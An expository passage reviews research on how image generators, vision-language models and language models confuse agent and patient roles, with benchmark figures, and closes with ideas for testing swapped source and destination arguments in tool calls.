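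The bias is the score for the reversed prompt minus the score for the actual one. For example, SDXL's images for the uncommon prompts scored 56.6 for the actual prompt and 79.7 for its reverse, a bias of 23.1. A positive bias means that the image fits the reversed prompt better:

| Generator | Bias on common prompts | Bias on uncommon prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | −26.3 | 23.1 |
| SD3 | −29.3 | 17.2 |
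| SD3.5 | −33.6 | 20.9 |
| AuraFlow2 | −23.6 | 10.1 |
| DALL-E 3 | −27.7 | 16.0 |

All five generators seem to draw the common scene even when asked for the reverse, but part of this pattern may come from the scoring. With SDXL, the common description scored 84.0 on images drawn for it and 79.7 on images drawn for its reverse. The uncommon description scored 57.7 and 56.6 on the same two sets. A scorer that ignored the images and always gave common descriptions a higher score would produce similar numbers. When people rated some of DALL-E 3's images, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with the bias score.

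Malakouti and Kovashka argue that rarity alone can't explain the failures, because generators can draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also rare. They blame the large number of images that show the reverse. Their repair, ReBind, works around those images:

1. A language model replaces one participant at a time. "Mouse chasing boy" keeps the mouse as the chaser, and "boy chasing cat" keeps the cat as the one chased.
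2. DALL-E 3 draws these scenes, and the researchers keep the images that fit the prompt better than its reverse.
3. They train SDXL on these images, then ask it for a mouse chasing a cat.

ReBind reduced SDXL's bias on uncommon prompts from 23.1 to 7.9. Almost all of the change came from the score for the reversed prompt, which fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The score for the actual prompt rose only from 56.6 to 57.9, so the images became less like the common scene but not much more like the requested one. People still preferred ReBind's images in 69% of comparisons and SDXL's originals in 22%.

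The improvement was also smaller for relations outside the training set. Malakouti and Kovashka trained one model on six relations, which reduced the bias from 19.5 to 1.4 on reversed scenes with familiar relations and participants. For feeding and kissing, which were not among the six, the bias fell only from 38.3 to 36.4.

### Training on both directions

If unbalanced training data cause the problem, training on both directions equally should help. Malakouti and Kovashka tried this with SDXL, and the bias on uncommon prompts fell only to 14.7. However, their training images came from DALL-E 3, which often generated the common scene even for the uncommon prompts.

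Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, ran a cleaner test. They trained SDXL on 40 images of a cat chasing a mouse and 40 of a mouse chasing a cat, most of which designers had corrected by hand. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 80 images of a cat chasing a dog and 80 of a dog chasing a cat. The table shows how many of 30 images were correct:

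| Prompt | Before training | After training on mouse and cat | After training on cat and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse chasing cat | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cat chasing mouse | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Bull chasing man | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Man chasing bull | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Training SDXL on both directions helped considerably with the pair in the training images but very little with other pairs. Even for the trained pair, the number of images that showed a cat chasing a mouse when the prompt asked for a mouse chasing a cat rose from 2 to 6. SDXL had become better at drawing a chase, but it often still gave the animals the wrong roles.

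When asked for a mouse chasing a cat, SDXL before training left out an animal in 12 images, drew the animals running but not chasing in 7, and reversed the roles in only 2. It was almost as bad at drawing a cat chasing a mouse, so its main problem was not a bias toward the more common direction.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the generator has learned relations poorly and that unbalanced data are not the core problem, which contradicts Malakouti and Kovashka's explanation. Their experiment used 80 or 160 images, far too few to show the effect of balancing all the original training data, so it can't settle the disagreement. The experiment does show that a generator can learn both directions for one pair without learning a general rule about who chases whom.

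The common direction mattered more in stronger generators. DALL-E 3 drew a dog chasing a cat correctly in 21 of 30 images, but a cat chasing a dog in only 4 of 30. Among images with a clear chaser, the dog was the chaser in 21 of 22 for the first prompt and 9 of 13 for the second, so the prompt may have had some effect, although the sample is small. With CogView-3-Plus, the dog was the chaser in every clear chase for both prompts.

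The order in which a prompt mentions things also causes errors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Order Is Not Layout* that image generators tend to put the first thing mentioned on the left. The same pattern holds in 87% to 89% of suitable images in two large web collections. The team then gave eight generators a picture of two subjects, such as a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and a prompt that assigned each an action.

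The generators gave the actions to the correct subjects 74% to 96% of the time when the prompt named the subjects from left to right, and 62% to 92% of the time when it named them from right to left. Only part of this drop concerns agents and patients, because some prompts described one subject acting on the other while others gave the subjects independent actions.

Training on mirrored images weakened the link between order of mention and layout. The accuracy of the generator FLUX-dev rose from 25% to 49% in tests where the correct layout was the opposite of the order of mention. But when the prompt named the subjects from right to left, its accuracy at assigning actions rose only from 77% to 80%.

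### The bag-of-words finding

Models that match pictures to captions have had similar problems. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, turns a picture and a caption into one vector each and compares the vectors. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP and three similar models on a benchmark called ARO. One part paired each of 23,937 pictures with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Most of the models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing.

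Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace this to contrastive training, in which a model learns to pick out each picture's caption among many. If only one caption mentions a horse and grass, the model can find it without knowing which is eating the other. Shuffling the words in the captions barely changed most models' scores on standard matching tests. The researchers therefore trained CLIP to reject captions with the words in the wrong order, and its scores on ARO improved.

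*The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model could do well on ARO without seeing the pictures. GPT-2, which receives only text, chose the more probable caption and was right 85% of the time on relations, compared with 60% for CLIP. The words alone are often enough to identify the correct caption because, for example, a plate is usually on a table.

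They also examined the repair on the part of ARO that tests which object has which property. Training with reordered captions raised accuracy to 75%, compared with 63% for ordinary training on the same data. But on the pictures where language models chose the wrong caption, it scored 62% and ordinary training scored 60%, so the repaired model had mostly learned which captions sound plausible.

This objection undermines high scores on ARO more than low ones. A model that scores near 50% has neither used the picture to identify the roles nor exploited the plausibility of the captions.

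More recent work has removed this shortcut and still found the weakness in CLIP. *Can the Parts Fool the Test?* (2026) used captions that swapped left and right. Both objects were in the picture, so only their positions could decide the answer. CLIP's similarity score and a bilinear probe trained on its vectors both performed near chance. The probe's failure suggests that the direction of the relation is missing from the vectors, or at least hard to recover, and that a better way of comparing them might not help.

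Vision-language models that include a full language model can do more. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) compared hidden states for the same object when a question asked where it was and when it served as the reference point. The average difference gave a direction for role. Shifting both objects' states along this direction, each away from its actual role, disrupted the model's spatial answers, whichever object the question mentioned first. These models therefore appear to encode the roles and use them. However, disrupting an answer is weaker evidence than reversing it, and some role edits inside language models had the same limitation.

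### Pictures that contradict common sense

*Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 400 pictures with unusual roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. The models had to choose between a sentence that described the picture and one that swapped the roles to describe a more ordinary event. People were right 95% of the time, and four closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 81% to 89%. Eight smaller open models that answered immediately scored 33% to 48%.

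A model that could not tell who was chasing whom and guessed at random would score about 50%. Scores well below that suggest that models tend to choose the ordinary sentence. But every picture showed the unusual direction, so a model could score 100% by always choosing the unusual sentence. The test would be fairer with an equal number of ordinary pictures.

Some of the models picked up more about who did what to whom than their answers suggested. Qwen3-VL 8B chose the right sentence only 38% of the time, but stronger models that saw only its description of the picture chose correctly 76% of the time. In some other errors, a model's written reasoning reached the right answer but its final choice was the opposite.

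### ROLECUE

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) removes the clue of which direction is more common by using pictures in which either person could plausibly be the agent. Each of the 192 pictures shows one person in a red shirt and another in a blue shirt, with one doing something to the other, such as pushing, lifting or feeding them. The sentences are in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla, and mention either the agent or the patient first.

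Each model answered three kinds of question: who is acting in the picture, who is acting according to the sentence, and whether the two agree. The first question tests whether the model can recognise the roles. All eight main models were at least 99% accurate on the pictures used for their main results. Four of them had trouble with chasing, which is hard to recognise in a still picture, so the researchers left it out for those models.

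The table shows some of the failures. Guessing would give 50% in every column:

| Model | Sentences | Picture alone | Sentence alone | Picture and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | Japanese, patient first | 99.4% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Japanese, agent first | 99.0% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | German, patient first | 99.4% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | German, patient first | 100% | 15.6% | 6.8% |

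MiniCPM failed because it misread the sentences. It usually took the first person mentioned to be the agent, so it reversed the roles in most of these sentences. Comparing a reversed reading with the picture almost always gives the wrong answer, so MiniCPM scored only 6.8%.

InternVL3.5 8B could identify the agent in both the picture and the sentence, so comparing its two separate answers would have given about 99% accuracy. When asked directly whether the picture and the sentence agreed, it answered yes for 99.4% of the true sentences and 90.3% of the false ones. Half the sentences were true, so its accuracy was about 54.5%.

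Abtahi and Maksud then raised the score needed to count an answer as yes, choosing the cut-off from labelled examples of other actions. Accuracy rose to 87.8%. The model's scores for true and false sentences must therefore have differed, even though it had nearly always answered yes. Much of this failure came from a bias towards yes rather than a lack of information about the roles.

Telling the models to identify both agents before answering did not reliably help. This instruction reduced Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on Japanese sentences with the agent first from 62.5% to 54.2%. The models still had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out the two agents and compare them.

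Some models mostly avoid these failures. Qwen3-VL 32B was nearly perfect in all six languages. InternVL3.5 38B scored at least 90% on sentences that put the patient first, and three versions of GPT-5.6 also generally did well.

### Text and tool calls

Models that read only text are also biased towards common events. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models had to understand a sentence while doing a second task. The second task particularly reduced accuracy on implausible sentences, which models often interpreted as plausible ones. GPT-4o frequently made this mistake with passive sentences. The models did better on the same kind of sentence without the second task, so the error can't come entirely from being unable to work out who did what to whom.

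Role errors can do more damage when a model takes actions. It often carries out an instruction by making a tool call, which names a program and its arguments. A call to copy files from one folder to another needs a source and a destination. If both folders exist, a call that swaps them still has the right format and may run without an error message.

The available studies of tool use give little indication of how often this happens, because they count swaps together with other mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a classification with seven types of error. A swapped source and destination would count as "incorrect argument values", as would a misspelled folder name. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025) found errors in the inputs to business software, mostly wrong types or values, in 20% to 40% of test cases. It also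 doesn't count swaps separately.

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) comes closer, because its agents move objects between bins. Its error types include naming a source bin that doesn't contain the object and giving the same bin as source and destination. If an agent swapped the two bins, the mistake would usually be counted as the first type, since the object would not be in the destination yet. But an agent that had forgotten where the object was would make the same error.

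A wrong action may come from the software between the model and the computer rather than from the model itself. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software altered 12% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without an error message 80.7% of the time. Judgements based on session records attributed 95.1% of failures to the model, although the software had caused more than half of them. Anyone counting swapped arguments would therefore need to check both the call the model wrote and the action that followed.

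A test modelled on ROLECUE could isolate role errors in tool calls. The model would copy files between two folders with neutral names, following instructions that mention the source first half the time and the destination first otherwise. Researchers would also vary whether the tool takes the source or the destination as its first argument, and separately ask the model which folder holds the originals. If the model answered correctly but swapped the folders in the call, it would have identified the direction of the copy but failed to use it in the call.

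Familiar tasks could then show whether a model is biased towards the more common direction. For example, people probably copy files to a backup more often than they restore them from one. If a model handled neutral folders well but sometimes overwrote the backup when asked to restore from it, it would be following the usual direction instead of the instruction.
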